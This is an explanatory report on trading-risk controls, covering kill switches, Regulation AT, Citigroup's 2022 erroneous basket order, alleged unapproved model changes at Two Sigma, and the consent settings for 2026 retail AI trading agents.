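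The main objection is that a false alarm can also cost a firm money, because many firms hold positions that offset each other. Suppose a firm buys $50 million of share index futures and starts selling the same value of the underlying shares to offset the risk, but an automatic switch wrongly stops it after it has sold $10 million. The firm is left with $40 million of unhedged futures, and if the market falls 1% before trading resumes, it loses $400,000.

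The cost of waiting for a person depends on how fast the program is losing money. If it is losing $170,000 a second, as Knight's did on average, and a person takes five minutes longer than a machine to stop it, the delay costs $51 million. The automatic switch would then be worth having even if it caused 127 false alarms for every real fault and each one cost $400,000, which is a pessimistic figure because the market might rise instead. If the program is losing only $1,000 a second, the same delay costs $300,000, which is less than one such false alarm.

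So it makes sense to automate the response to faults that could ruin the firm quickly, and to let people decide about slow or ambiguous ones. A firm can also lose less from false alarms by stopping one algorithm instead of the whole firm, or by blocking only the orders that would increase its risk. In the example, a switch that blocked only those orders would stop further purchases of futures but let the firm finish selling the shares. Such a switch needs its own record of the firm's positions. One that relied on Power Peg's faulty count would have let it keep buying.

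An automatic stop can also harm other traders if many firms' systems pause at once, as they did in the 2010 flash crash. A person might notice that the whole market is in trouble and keep trading in smaller amounts, although many people chose to stay out during that crash. One consultant interviewed about RTS 6 had seen firms move towards earlier human intervention so they would need the kill switch less often.

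A kill switch could also cover the whole market. A regulator in the interviews thought an official switch could in theory use information from many exchanges, but doubted that regulators would see a problem quickly enough to use it. The Bank of England has since become more interested. Computer Weekly reports that it is considering with other central banking organisations whether faulty AI models could make market-wide limits or kill switches necessary. They are running simulations to find out which features of AI agents would make the agents all react the same way.

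There is less disagreement that a person should decide whether to restart trading. But a firm with open positions can't wait long, so someone with the authority to restart has to be available.

### The American proposal that failed

The United States considered similar rules for futures trading and dropped them. In November 2015 the CFTC, the futures regulator, proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have required many trading firms with direct access to futures exchanges to register with the CFTC. Firms using algorithms would have had to set pre-trade limits, test their programs, and report on their controls every year. Their staff would have had to monitor live trading and have the authority to switch off a program and cancel its orders.

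The fiercest argument was about source code, the text programmers write to create a program. Firms would have had to store their code and let the CFTC or the Department of Justice inspect it without a subpoena. Supporters could point out that investigators may need the code to find the cause of a market disruption. Firms said that the code was their most valuable secret, that a leak or hack could expose it to rivals, and that a subpoena would at least give them a chance to object.

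Critics also objected that it would have been costly and wasteful for the trading firm, its broker and the exchange each to check the same order. Some duplication is useful, since the firm's own check may fail. But three layers of checks also add delay and expense, and smaller firms would have been affected most.

In November 2016, the CFTC proposed a compromise that would have reduced the layers of checks from three to two and registered only firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day. Its staff would have needed a subpoena or the commissioners' approval to see source code. This did not satisfy opponents, including Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who became acting chairman two months later. The proposal stalled, and the CFTC withdrew it in 2020.

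In December 2020 the CFTC adopted three principles for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Brokers that clear futures trades have separate duties to limit their customers' risk. The principles do not require a trading firm to name the person who approves an algorithm, test it before release or have someone independent monitor it.

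An exchange can block an order that is too large, but it can't tell from the order whether anyone tested the program that sent it. Relying on exchanges has one advantage in futures, because a contract usually trades on only one exchange. A firm that wants to trade E-minis has to use CME, so CME can impose a strict check with less risk of losing business than a stockbroker faced in 2009.

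## Citigroup, 2022: warnings overridden and alerts missed

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited (Citi), Citigroup's London broker, meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created a basket of sell orders worth $444 billion. Automatic limits stopped most of it, but Citi still sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the rest. RTS 6 had been in force for more than four years, and Citi had hard blocks, soft blocks, a confirmation screen and two teams watching live trading.

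Most of what is known comes from the notices that two British regulators issued when they fined Citi: the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). (The PRA is the Prudential Regulation Authority.)

### A value in the quantity box

The trader worked on the Delta One desk, which sells clients derivatives that follow share prices and trades the underlying shares to offset Citi's risk. It was a public holiday in Britain, and that morning a client wanted to sell futures on the MSCI World, an index of shares in many countries. Buying them would expose Citi to a fall in prices, so the trader set out to sell shares, starting with $58 million of European ones.

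A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader went straight to the order management system and picked a ready-made index of European shares outside the UK. The system had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units, and each unit was worth $7,684.40:

58 million × $7,684.40 ≈ $446 billion

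The regulators put the basket at $444 billion, about 7,700 times what the trader wanted.

The trader did check the total, but the field they looked at took its price from an outside data feed that was down, and the system used a price of −1 instead. The field displayed −58,000,000, and the trader was expecting 58 million. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct value. An empty field would have been much safer than a made-up price, because the trader would have had to look elsewhere. ESMA now includes warnings about old data in its examples of controls against erroneous orders, even for firms that trade without algorithms.

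### From $444 billion to $1.4 billion

The basket contained 349 orders, each for a different company's shares. They shrank in stages:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Left after the order system's hard blocks | 291 | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the algorithmic trading system | 284 | $189 billion |
| Never suspended during trading | 42 | $24.6 billion |
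| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Two hard blocks first cancelled any single order for more than $2 billion or more than 200 million shares, which removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. The $2 billion limit was far too loose for the basket the trader intended. The average order in that basket would have been about $166,000, so an order could be 12,000 times too large and still pass.

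The blocks also treated each order separately. When 58 orders in one basket break limits as loose as these, the whole basket is probably wrong. If the system had cancelled the basket whenever one order hit a hard block, none of it would have reached the market. That rule would sometimes delay a good basket because of one bad order, but the trader could remove that order and resubmit the rest.

The order system also had soft blocks on orders above $50 million, orders above 30% of a share's average daily trading volume, and baskets above $100 million in total. The trader overrode them all with one click.

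A "Final Trade Confirmation" box then showed that 291 orders remained, worth about $196 billion in total. This was the trader's best chance to catch the mistake, because the box was short and the total was correct. Neither regulator explains why the trader clicked "OK", but someone who had just checked the size and seen the expected number may have treated the box as a formality.

The orders went to Citi's algorithmic trading system, which rejected seven of them because of missing data or markets closed for the holiday. That removed another $7 billion, largely by luck. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads an order over the day, following each share's usual trading pattern. The FCA found that it worked as Citi expected. Unlike Knight's router, it correctly carried out a person's mistaken instruction. Spreading out the $189 billion of orders also gave Citi some time.

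While the algorithm was selling, four automatic controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. Some suspensions happened because the system was sending messages too fast. One control suspended an order if the share's price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citi had set this limit at 5% in 2015 and raised it to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile. Nobody reviewed the new limit until after the accident, and on 2 May the control suspended only eight orders. Both regulators concluded that Citi would have sold less with the limit at 5%. The control could act only after a share's price had moved, so even at 5% it could have reduced the damage but not prevented it.

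Citi sold an average of about $1.7 million of shares a second, and 24 times the intended amount in total. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The regulators say only that the sales "coincided" with the fall. Citi lost $48 million, or about 3.4% of the value it sold.

Citi sold $1.4 billion of the mistaken basket and avoided selling the other 99.7%. That percentage makes its controls look better than they were, because it would have been even higher if the trader had typed an extra zero and Citi had still sold $1.4 billion.

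### The limit that New York had

London had no hard block on a basket's total value. Citi's Delta One desk in New York had used one since May 2013. On the day of the accident, its limit was $4 billion, about 69 times the value of the intended basket but less than 1% of the mistaken one. The same limit in London would have cancelled the whole basket before any order left the order system.

According to the FCA, a second missing limit would also have stopped every order. London had a hard block on orders above 95% of a share's average daily volume if they bypassed the algorithms, but no such limit for orders sent to the algorithms. Citi may have thought an algorithm could handle a large order more safely by spreading it out, but that would justify only a higher limit.

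Citi added both missing limits by 13 May, 11 days after the accident. It also cut the $2 billion limit on single orders to $250 million and returned the price limit to 5%. Neither notice explains why London had gone without the basket limit for nine years, but Citi made these changes so quickly that technical difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

Better testing might have exposed the gap. Citi tested each system's controls separately and never followed an order through all of them. The PRA points out that Citi had therefore not tested what later systems would do with an order after a trader mistakenly overrode a soft block. A tester could have entered a far too large basket in a test system, clicked through the warnings and seen how much of it the later systems let through.

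### 711 warnings in one box

The order system put every warning about the basket into a single pop-up box. There were 711 of them, one per line, and the box showed 18 lines at a time:

711 ÷ 18 = 39.5, so a full reading took 40 screens

Reading every line at three seconds each would take about 36 minutes. The box had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader could click either without scrolling.

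According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the other 646 were soft. Mixing the two made the box harder to interpret. The hard blocks needed no decision from the trader, but they were good evidence that something was badly wrong.

The most important warning, about the basket's total value, was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing data it showed only that the value "cannot be found". Even a trader who read all 40 screens would not have found the total there, though they might have noticed the mistake from the individual warnings.

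Both regulators criticise Citi for letting traders override the warnings without reading them. But forcing traders to scroll through 40 screens would probably lead them to scroll quickly rather than read. Nearly all the warnings had the same cause, and one line stating that the basket was worth $444 billion could have replaced them.

Traders on this desk had learned to treat the pop-up warning as routine. In November 2020, a Delta One trader closed a similar pop-up and sent a basket with price limits that a faulty software update had added. Citi's loss was minor. The trader said afterwards that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits.

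An invented example shows how that happens. A trader sends 20 baskets a day, each basket brings up a warning box, and one box a year points to a real mistake. Over 250 trading days the trader sees 5,000 boxes, 4,999 of them false alarms. Reading them carefully, at a minute each, takes 83 hours. The firm would find that time worthwhile if it prevented a $48 million loss, but the trader has closed thousands of harmless boxes and has little reason to expect the next one to be different. If the firm removed 4,950 of the false alarms, the trader could read the remaining 50 boxes in less than an hour a year, and one of them would point to a real mistake.

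### Why people dismiss warnings

Much of the research on this comes from medicine, where software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions and reminds them of recommended care. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York, using records of about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug warnings from 2010 to mid-2013. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

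The researchers compared two explanations. People may get too many warnings to pick out the useful ones, or they may grow used to a particular warning and stop noticing it. The results favoured the first explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. A clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept about 14% with one more per visit and 10% with two more. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

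There was little sign that people stopped noticing familiar warnings. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients seen later in the season may already have had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite did find such a decline. Doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

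The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If people get used to a warning, changing how it looks may help. If they are overloaded, the firm has to remove warnings, because a redesigned box with 711 lines would be little better than the old one.

Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept warnings. This suggests that haste does not explain overrides, but the evidence is weak because the researchers did not measure time pressure directly.

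The study also can't show how many of the dismissed warnings mattered. Many overrides are correct, and a doctor may know something about the patient that isn't in the software. The 30% figure can't be applied to a trader facing 711 lines at once. But the basic problem is similar, and it also affects the approval prompts that AI agents send their users.

A hospital study, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, gives a closer parallel to hard and soft blocks. Its software had three levels of alert:

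| Level | Prescriptions flagged | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The differences are large, but alert strength doesn't explain all of them. The hospital used different alert levels for different kinds of error, and doctors may have been more willing to correct the more dangerous ones. The results still suggest that a firm shouldn't rely on a mild reminder to stop a serious mistake.

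Removing useless warnings helps, but perhaps not much. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before their hospital dropped the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. Other proposed remedies include ranking alerts by severity and asking for a reason when someone overrides a serious one. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review, notes that single-site studies have shown these to be feasible, which is fairly weak evidence.

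ESMA suggests that traders retype an order before overriding a soft block. At Citi, this would have helped only if the trader had been required to enter the order's value in dollars, because a trader retyping the quantity might well have entered 58 million again. The trader would also have entered 58 million as the dollar value, but the system could then have compared it with $444 billion and rejected the order, even if the trader hadn't noticed the error.

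Firms can also learn from the warnings that people dismiss. ESMA expects firms to count how often each pre-trade control is triggered and to use those counts when reviewing its limits. If traders override a soft block every time, its limit is probably too low or it concerns something they don't consider a risk. Either way, the block makes them less likely to read the next warning.

### Two teams that were supposed to be watching

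After the trader clicked "OK", two teams had a chance to notice the mistake.

The Algorithmic Service Desk normally watched the orders that Citi's own traders sent to its algorithms. It was short of staff, and one post had been vacant for a year despite Citi's efforts to fill it. On 2 May the desk was on planned leave. At 8:48, eight minutes before the trader sent the basket, it handed its duties to the Electronic Execution desk, which mainly looked after clients' orders. The FCA says there was a "general understanding" that this desk would provide cover, but it did not usually monitor suspended orders from Citi's own desks.

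Between 8:56:40 and 8:56:46, the monitoring screen received 284 alerts, each about an order of more than $25 million. At about 47 a second, they came too fast to read individually, but staff could see from the screen that all the orders came from one desk and one trader, which was enough reason to phone that trader. Nobody on the covering desk did so or passed the alerts on. If someone had called and the trader had cancelled within two minutes, Citi, selling at its average pace, would have sold about $200 million of shares instead of $1.4 billion.

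Staff on the covering desk noticed that the market was falling. They answered clients' questions about it, called other trading desks and searched the news for a cause, as is natural when prices drop in 13 countries at once. They didn't connect the fall to the suspended orders from their own firm that filled their screen. They learned of Citi's part from a senior manager, after the trader had cancelled the orders.

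Citi had already had trouble with this screen in May 2018, when the Electronic Execution desk dealt with only one of two matching orders to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares. Citi lost $2.7 million. The screen had not linked the two orders or ranked alerts by size, so staff worked through the alerts one at a time. Citi's own review recommended ranking them.

The second team, E-Trading Risk and Controls, provided the independent real-time monitoring that regulators require. It used a different system, which filtered out all but eight of the alerts about the basket. In their notices, both regulators sometimes call these information alerts, which announced each large order, and sometimes suspension alerts, which reported that a control had halted an order. The numbers fit suspension alerts better, because the PRA says that the filter removed 226 of 234 suspension alerts, leaving eight.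 Leaving eight of the 284 information alerts would have meant removing 276.

If that is right, the filter hid nearly all the evidence that Citi's own controls were halting orders. Filtering is a sensible response to too many alerts, and the research on doctors supports it, but the filter has to keep a record of what it removes. It may be safe to ignore one suspended order, but not 226 from the same basket in a few minutes. The filter could have combined them into one alert showing their number and total value.

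The team emailed the covering desk about the eight alerts at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. Nobody at the desk, which had already missed the problem, replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

This greatly reduced the benefit of having a second team. Two teams that each independently catch 80% of errors will together catch 96%. But if the second team can only email the first, it adds little on a morning when the first is too busy to look at its alerts. The second team needed a way to reach the trader directly or to suspend the orders itself.

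At 9:07 the trader opened a risk report to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. They expected Citi to have a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if prices rose. Instead, it had an $800 million position that would gain if prices fell, and that position was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order system, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 9:10:30. Neither notice explains why cancelling took several attempts, but a trader should be able to do it on the first.

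### Earlier warnings from auditors and the regulator

Citi's internal auditors had identified part of the problem almost two years earlier. In August 2020 they reported that nobody was checking whether traders in Europe had good reasons to override soft blocks, including those in the order system that the Delta One trader later used. They warned that this could lead to mistaken orders and disrupt the market. Citi's compliance staff made a similar criticism that October. In November an audit of the Delta One desk rated only 61% of the controls it tested as effective and found that the desk relied heavily on manual work.

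In another incident, in May 2021, Citi's monitoring team missed a fault completely. Citi had asked its programmers to switch off some checks in its order router that another system was already doing. Because of a software bug, the change also switched off the check for duplicate orders, and nobody noticed for four months. The router then sent an exchange about 600 orders a second, more than a million in all, before Citi stopped it. The exchange spotted the problem, but Citi's monitors saw no alerts because the check that should have produced them was off.

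Traders could also change some limits themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders changed the maximum size in a price-quoting system about 985 times without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, so this wasn't a general attempt to get round it, but the limit was weak as a hard block because traders could change it so freely.

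The PRA had repeatedly told Citi that its controls fell short. In August 2020, the PRA wrote to several firms about the importance of hard and soft blocks on large trades, and asked each to assess itself. Citi replied in March 2021, admitting weaknesses on all 11 issues and listing 59 things to fix. That November, the PRA again expressed "significant regulatory concern".

The PRA accepts that Citi fixed a large majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had found by the end of May 2022. None of the warnings in the notice was specifically about the missing basket limit. One audit in November 2020 judged that Citi's automatic checks on orders, and its monitoring of the resulting alerts, were working well, though testing monitoring on a normal day would not show what happens when the usual team is on leave.

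### The fines

The FCA fined Citi £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The FCA based its fine on the revenue of the desks that used the order system since May 2013, when New York got its basket limit. In effect, it treated the failure as lasting the nine years without a safeguard, not just the day of the mistaken order.

In Germany, BaFin also fined Citigroup's Frankfurt firm €13 million (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The firm had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London, according to Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024), but was still responsible for its own controls.

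Citi described the case as "an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes", according to The TRADE's *Trader’s error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*. That description is accurate but incomplete. The trader mistyped the order, dismissed the warnings and approved a total of $196 billion, but Citi could have planned for a mistake of this kind, as Knight could have planned for its technician's slip. The trader also corrected the error without help from the teams Citi employed to catch such mistakes.

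### Whether pressure played a part

The regulators blamed the design of the warning box, missing and badly set limits, understaffing, and slow fixes to known problems. Neither found that competitive pressure was a cause, and neither could quantify any financial benefit Citi gained from its failings.

The trader may still have felt some pressure to act quickly, since prices can move while a firm waits to hedge. But taking a minute to check the basket would have cost little. If the market had moved 0.1% against Citi in that time, the loss on $58 million of shares would have been $58,000, and the market could just as easily have moved in Citi's favour.

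It is harder to judge whether cost-cutting left the monitoring post empty, since Citi had been trying to fill it. A tight price limit halts many legitimate orders when markets are volatile, which inconveniences traders and clients. Citi therefore had a good reason to relax the limit in March 2020, but no comparable reason to leave it unreviewed for two years.

The missing basket limit is the hardest failure to blame on competition. Brokers that dropped their checks before 2011 did so because clients wanted speed and could move to a rival. This desk's trades took hours, and checking a basket's total value takes a tiny fraction of a second, so no client would have noticed the delay. Citi's New York desk had used such a limit for nine years.

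## Two Sigma: live trading models changed without approval

At Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, altered trading models allegedly ran for more than a year and a half before executives noticed, whereas Knight's and Citi's errors lasted less than an hour. The models' orders may have looked normal in size and price, in which case pre-trade controls would not have stopped them.

In January 2025, Two Sigma settled a case in which the SEC said the firm had waited four years to fix a weakness its staff had reported. That September, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged a former researcher, Jian Wu, with fraud over changes to the firm's models. The charges against Wu are allegations, and he was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them.

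### From data to forecast to trade

Two Sigma managed about $60 billion in 2023 and invested it largely according to computer models. *Hedge Fund Two Sigma Is Hit by Trading Scandal* (Zuckerman and Chung, 2023) describes the models as thousands of lines of code that take in data and make predictions, which determine trades.

A researcher builds a model that forecasts the prices of shares or other investments, and tests it on data. The firm then approves the model and releases it for use. A separate portfolio management and trading group decided whether to use a model and how much weight to give it, according to Wu's account in Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Researcher Fights Hedge Fund Over Blame for US$170 Mil Loss*.

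That group needs to know whether a new model adds anything to the ones the firm already has. Suppose two models' forecasts are typically wrong by the same amount, *e*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. The typical error of their average is then

*e* × √((1 + *r*) / 2)

Averaging the two models' forecasts makes the result about 29% more accurate if their errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), but no more accurate if the second model is a copy of the first (*r* = 1).

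The SEC alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that Wu told Two Sigma his models made unique forecasts. It says he secretly changed at least 14 of them between November 2021 and August 2023 so that they effectively replicated the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

### One number in a database

A model's behaviour depends on its code and its parameters, the numbers the code uses when it runs. According to SEC findings reported in ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), Two Sigma kept some models' parameters in a database that numerous employees could access without restriction. An employee could therefore get a model approved and later change what it did without changing its code.

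In an invented example, a new model blends its own forecast with the average forecast of the firm's existing models. A parameter, *w*, sets the existing models' share of the blend:

forecast = (1 − *w*) × new forecast + *w* × existing forecast

The firm approves the model with *w* at 0.1, and the researcher later changes it to 0.9:

| | New forecast | Existing forecast | Blend as approved | Blend after the change |
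|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share A | +2% | −1% | +1.7% | −0.7% |
| Share B | −1% | +2% | −0.7% | +1.7% |

The new model now mostly repeats the existing ones. If the trading group gives the new model 20% of the total weight and the existing models 80%, the new forecasts should have 18% of the influence on the firm's trades. After the change they have 2%, so the firm relies on its old forecasts more than it intended.

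The same change can help one fund and hurt another. Suppose two funds use only this model, and one trades share A while the other trades share B. For each percentage point of forecast rise, a fund buys $100 million of its share, and for each point of forecast fall it bets $100 million against the share. Both shares then rise 2%:

| | As approved | After the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
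| Fund trading A | gains $3.4 million | loses $1.4 million | −$4.8 million |
| Fund trading B | loses $1.4 million | gains $3.4 million | +$4.8 million |

Investors in the first fund are $4.8 million worse off because of a change that nobody approved, even though no money passes from one fund to the other and the firm's overall result is the same.

One person close to the case told Zuckerman and Chung that Wu had adjusted the models' calibration, not the models themselves. People in the industry may see calibration as more routine, but in the example it reverses both forecasts. Under ESMA's definition, whether a change is material depends on whether the algorithm's behaviour may change, not on which part someone edited. Aaron Brown, a veteran of quantitative trading with no knowledge of the case, said that well-run firms require disclosure and approval for both kinds of change.

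### Who gained and who lost

In October 2023 Two Sigma told clients that the changes had earned some funds $450 million more than they would otherwise have made and cost others $170 million. The funds that gained included some that held executives' and employees' own money and some open to clients, while clients bore most of the losses.

The authorities' announcements allege that Wu wanted higher pay. They do not allege that he meant to favour his colleagues' funds, although that pattern looks bad. The firm's funds were $280 million better off in total, but clients whose funds had lost money did not benefit from that.

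Two Sigma voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts, and the SEC says the harm was at least that much. The firm also paid $90 million in civil penalties. Knight and Citi bore their own trading losses, but Two Sigma's clients bore the loss until the firm repaid them. The clients could hardly have protected themselves, because investors see a fund's results but not its models' settings.

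### Four years with a known weakness

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| By March 2019 | Staff identify the weakness. |
| November 2021 | Wu's alleged changes begin. |
| March 2023 | Two Sigma tells regulators that a dispute between its founders is a material risk. |
| Summer 2023 | Executives notice that some models are more closely correlated than expected, and trace this to Wu. |
| August 2023 | Two Sigma addresses the weakness. |
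| October 2023 | Two Sigma tells clients about the changes. |
| January 2025 | Two Sigma settles with the SEC. |
| September 2025 | The SEC and prosecutors charge Wu. |

Two Sigma had more than two and a half years to restrict the open access before the first alleged change. Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprints*, a law firm's note on the SEC's order, also says that Two Sigma knew about the problem from 2019. It remains unclear why Two Sigma did nothing for so long.

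Wu blames the founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel. At the time they were the only two members of the management committee, so a disagreement between them could block a decision. Parmar (2023), in *Cofounders of a $60 billion hedge fund disagree about nearly everything*, reports that they could not agree on the roles of top executives, among other things. In its March 2023 filing, the firm said the tension was already affecting employees' ability to carry out important research and engineering projects.

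Restricting access to a database could have been one of those projects, but the SEC does not link the weakness to the feud. Wu has an obvious interest in blaming his former bosses. A dispute over executives' roles doesn't explain why nobody lower down could restrict the database, unless such changes needed the founders' consent. The dispute has continued for years after the weakness ended, and two new arbitrations began in August 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Two Sigma’s Feuding Founders Head to Arbitration in Fresh Battle*.

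The firm may also have left access open for convenience. Wu says researchers often changed live models to fix technical problems, update data or make the models more efficient, and open access would have made that work faster. That is a reason to make changes easy to propose, but it doesn't explain why the firm let researchers alter live models without a second person's consent.

### Pay, and Wu's answer

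Wu said that Two Sigma paid him $4.2 million in 2020, $2.8 million in 2021 and about $23 million in 2022. Prosecutors allege that misleading tests and his changes inflated the 2022 figure. But people familiar with the case told Zuckerman and Chung that Wu was trying to improve the firm's performance, which would also have helped his career and pay.

A hypothetical example shows why a researcher might be tempted to copy existing models. Suppose a firm's existing models earn $100 million a year, and the firm pays researchers 5% of the profit credited to their models. A researcher whose new model adds $10 million gets $500,000. If the researcher instead disguises a copy of the existing models as something new, and the firm gives it 20% of the weight, the firm still earns $100 million. But it credits $20 million to the copy and pays the researcher $1 million.

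The firm could avoid this by paying for the profit a model adds, which is the firm's profit minus what it would have earned without the model. The copy adds no profit by this measure. The firm has to calculate the added profit from the forecasts the live model actually made, because using the approved version's forecasts would still credit the researcher with original work.

Wu gave his fullest answer on record in a court petition in December 2023, before he was charged. He wanted Two Sigma to name the people who had spoken to investors and journalists about him, so he could bring defamation claims. He blamed the losses on the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and on the investment decisions of the group that chose and weighted the models. He also said the firm had no formal policy requiring approval for changes to live models, and that researchers and engineers regularly made such changes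 without approval. Two Sigma called the defamation claim frivolous. The petition had ended by the end of 2024, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025).

The SEC's case against Two Sigma supports Wu's complaint about weak controls and makes it harder to treat every unapproved change at the firm as a sign of dishonesty. But weak controls do not rebut the charge of deception. If Wu told the trading group that copied forecasts were original, the group chose its weights on false information. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, also alleges that Wu made further changes to hide the earlier ones after the firm had found him out, which would be hard to describe as routine maintenance.

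### A different pressure from competition

Wu's alleged motive put his interests in conflict with his firm's. Unlike brokers before the Market Access Rule, Two Sigma could have added the missing check without losing clients to a rival. Restricting access to the database would not have slowed orders, and clients would presumably have welcomed it.

Competition may still have had an indirect effect. Investment firms compete for researchers, partly by offering very high pay for successful models, and researchers who can easily leave have some power over their managers. Parmar cites a report that a group of senior Two Sigma researchers threatened to quit unless Siegel stepped back. Such a firm might hesitate to impose rules that its researchers find irritating. This is speculation, and none of the official announcements says that Two Sigma left the database open to keep its staff or to keep up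 with rivals.

### Making an approval last

An approval should apply to one exact version of a model, including its parameters. A firm can enforce this with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents of the approved files. Changing *w* from 0.1 to 0.9 would produce a different fingerprint, and the trading system could block the model until someone approved the new version.

Researchers also shouldn't be able to write directly to the live database. They can propose a change, and someone whose pay doesn't depend on that model's results can release it. The firm needs a record of changes like the one RTS 6 requires, stored where the researcher cannot edit it, particularly if prosecutors are right that Wu tried to conceal what he did. A firm that suspects tampering should remove the person's access before asking them about it.

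Alerts are harder to get right, because staff may learn to dismiss frequent ones, as traders at Citi did with pop-up warnings. To limit alerts, the firm could approve a range for each parameter in advance, such as 0.05 to 0.15 for *w*. The system would record changes within the range without an alert, and would block any others and alert someone to review them. Urgent repairs could go live with one colleague's consent and expire after a day unless the usual approver accepted them.

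These measures all depend on knowing where a change might be made, and a firm may overlook a database or a data file. To guard against this, it can run an untouched copy of the approved model beside the live one and compare their forecasts on the same data. In the example, the approved copy would forecast a 1.7% rise for share A and the live model a 0.7% fall. Staff could see the difference that day, wherever the change had been made.

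Two Sigma eventually noticed a similar symptom, an unexpected correlation between models. If the new and existing forecasts in the example are uncorrelated and have equal variance, changing *w* from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the blend's correlation with the existing forecasts from 0.11 to 0.99. An automatic check could catch a jump that large within weeks. If a researcher raised *w* only to 0.3, the correlation would rise to 0.39, which staff might attribute to chance.

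None of this helps if the firm approves the wrong model in the first place. Prosecutors allege that Wu also secretly tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. A model approved on the basis of such a test would still match its fingerprint and the untouched copy. To catch this, someone other than the researcher has to choose the test data and run the test.

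## Retail brokers' AI agents in 2026

In 2026 several brokers began offering automated trading to ordinary customers. A customer tells an AI agent what to do in plain language, from making a simple purchase to running a strategy all night. The same person decides whether to trust the agent, watches it trade and has to stop it if it goes wrong. At Two Sigma, by contrast, one group built trading models and another decided whether to use them.

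### Three months of launches, then a bigger one

Public, a US broker, began releasing its Agents product on 31 March, according to the comparison website Finder. Moomoo, another trading platform, followed in April. On 27 May, Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect AI agents made by other companies, at first only to trade shares. Coinbase, a crypto exchange, released Coinbase for Agents on 11 June, and the financial firm SoFi launched Composer later that month, just after buying Composer Securities. Webull and eToro also let customers connect agents.

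These connections mostly suited people who were comfortable with AI software. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which customers can set up inside its ordinary app. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but the company's announcement said only that the product was "coming soon" to eligible US customers. By mid-November, Finder described it as available.

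### How an agent gets into the account

Robinhood connects outside agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI agent use another company's service. A customer adds Robinhood's link to a program such as Claude or ChatGPT, logs in on a desktop computer, opens a separate "agentic" account and deposits money in it.

Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools the agent can then use. One fetches share prices, one simulates an order and returns any warnings, one places an order, and one cancels an order that hasn't yet traded. Robinhood does not say that an agent must simulate an order before placing it.

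An agent can place orders only in the agentic account, but according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, it can read the account numbers, balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. The separate account therefore protects the customer's other money but not their financial information. Once that information reaches an outside AI company, it is subject to that company's terms.

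Robinhood has gradually widened what agents may trade. They can now buy options and crypto as well as shares, but they can't place options orders with several parts, transfer crypto or lend it.

Robinhood Agents lets customers pick an OpenAI or Anthropic model in the app and name the agent, and Robinhood supplies the connection. The agent still trades from a separate account, and customers can limit how much it trades at a time.

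### What the customer consents to

The products differ most in what a person has to approve. At one end, the customer consents to every order. At the other, the customer sets some limits, and the agent trades as it likes within them. Finder compared the disclosures of five companies, and together with Robinhood's own pages they give this picture:

| Form of consent | Product | How it works |
|---|---|---|
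| Every order | Coinbase Advisor | The customer must approve any action before the system takes it. |
| Every order, unless switched off | Robinhood Agents | Approval is on at the start, and the customer can turn it off at any time. |
| A strategy in advance | Public's Agents | The customer approves each agent before it goes live. |
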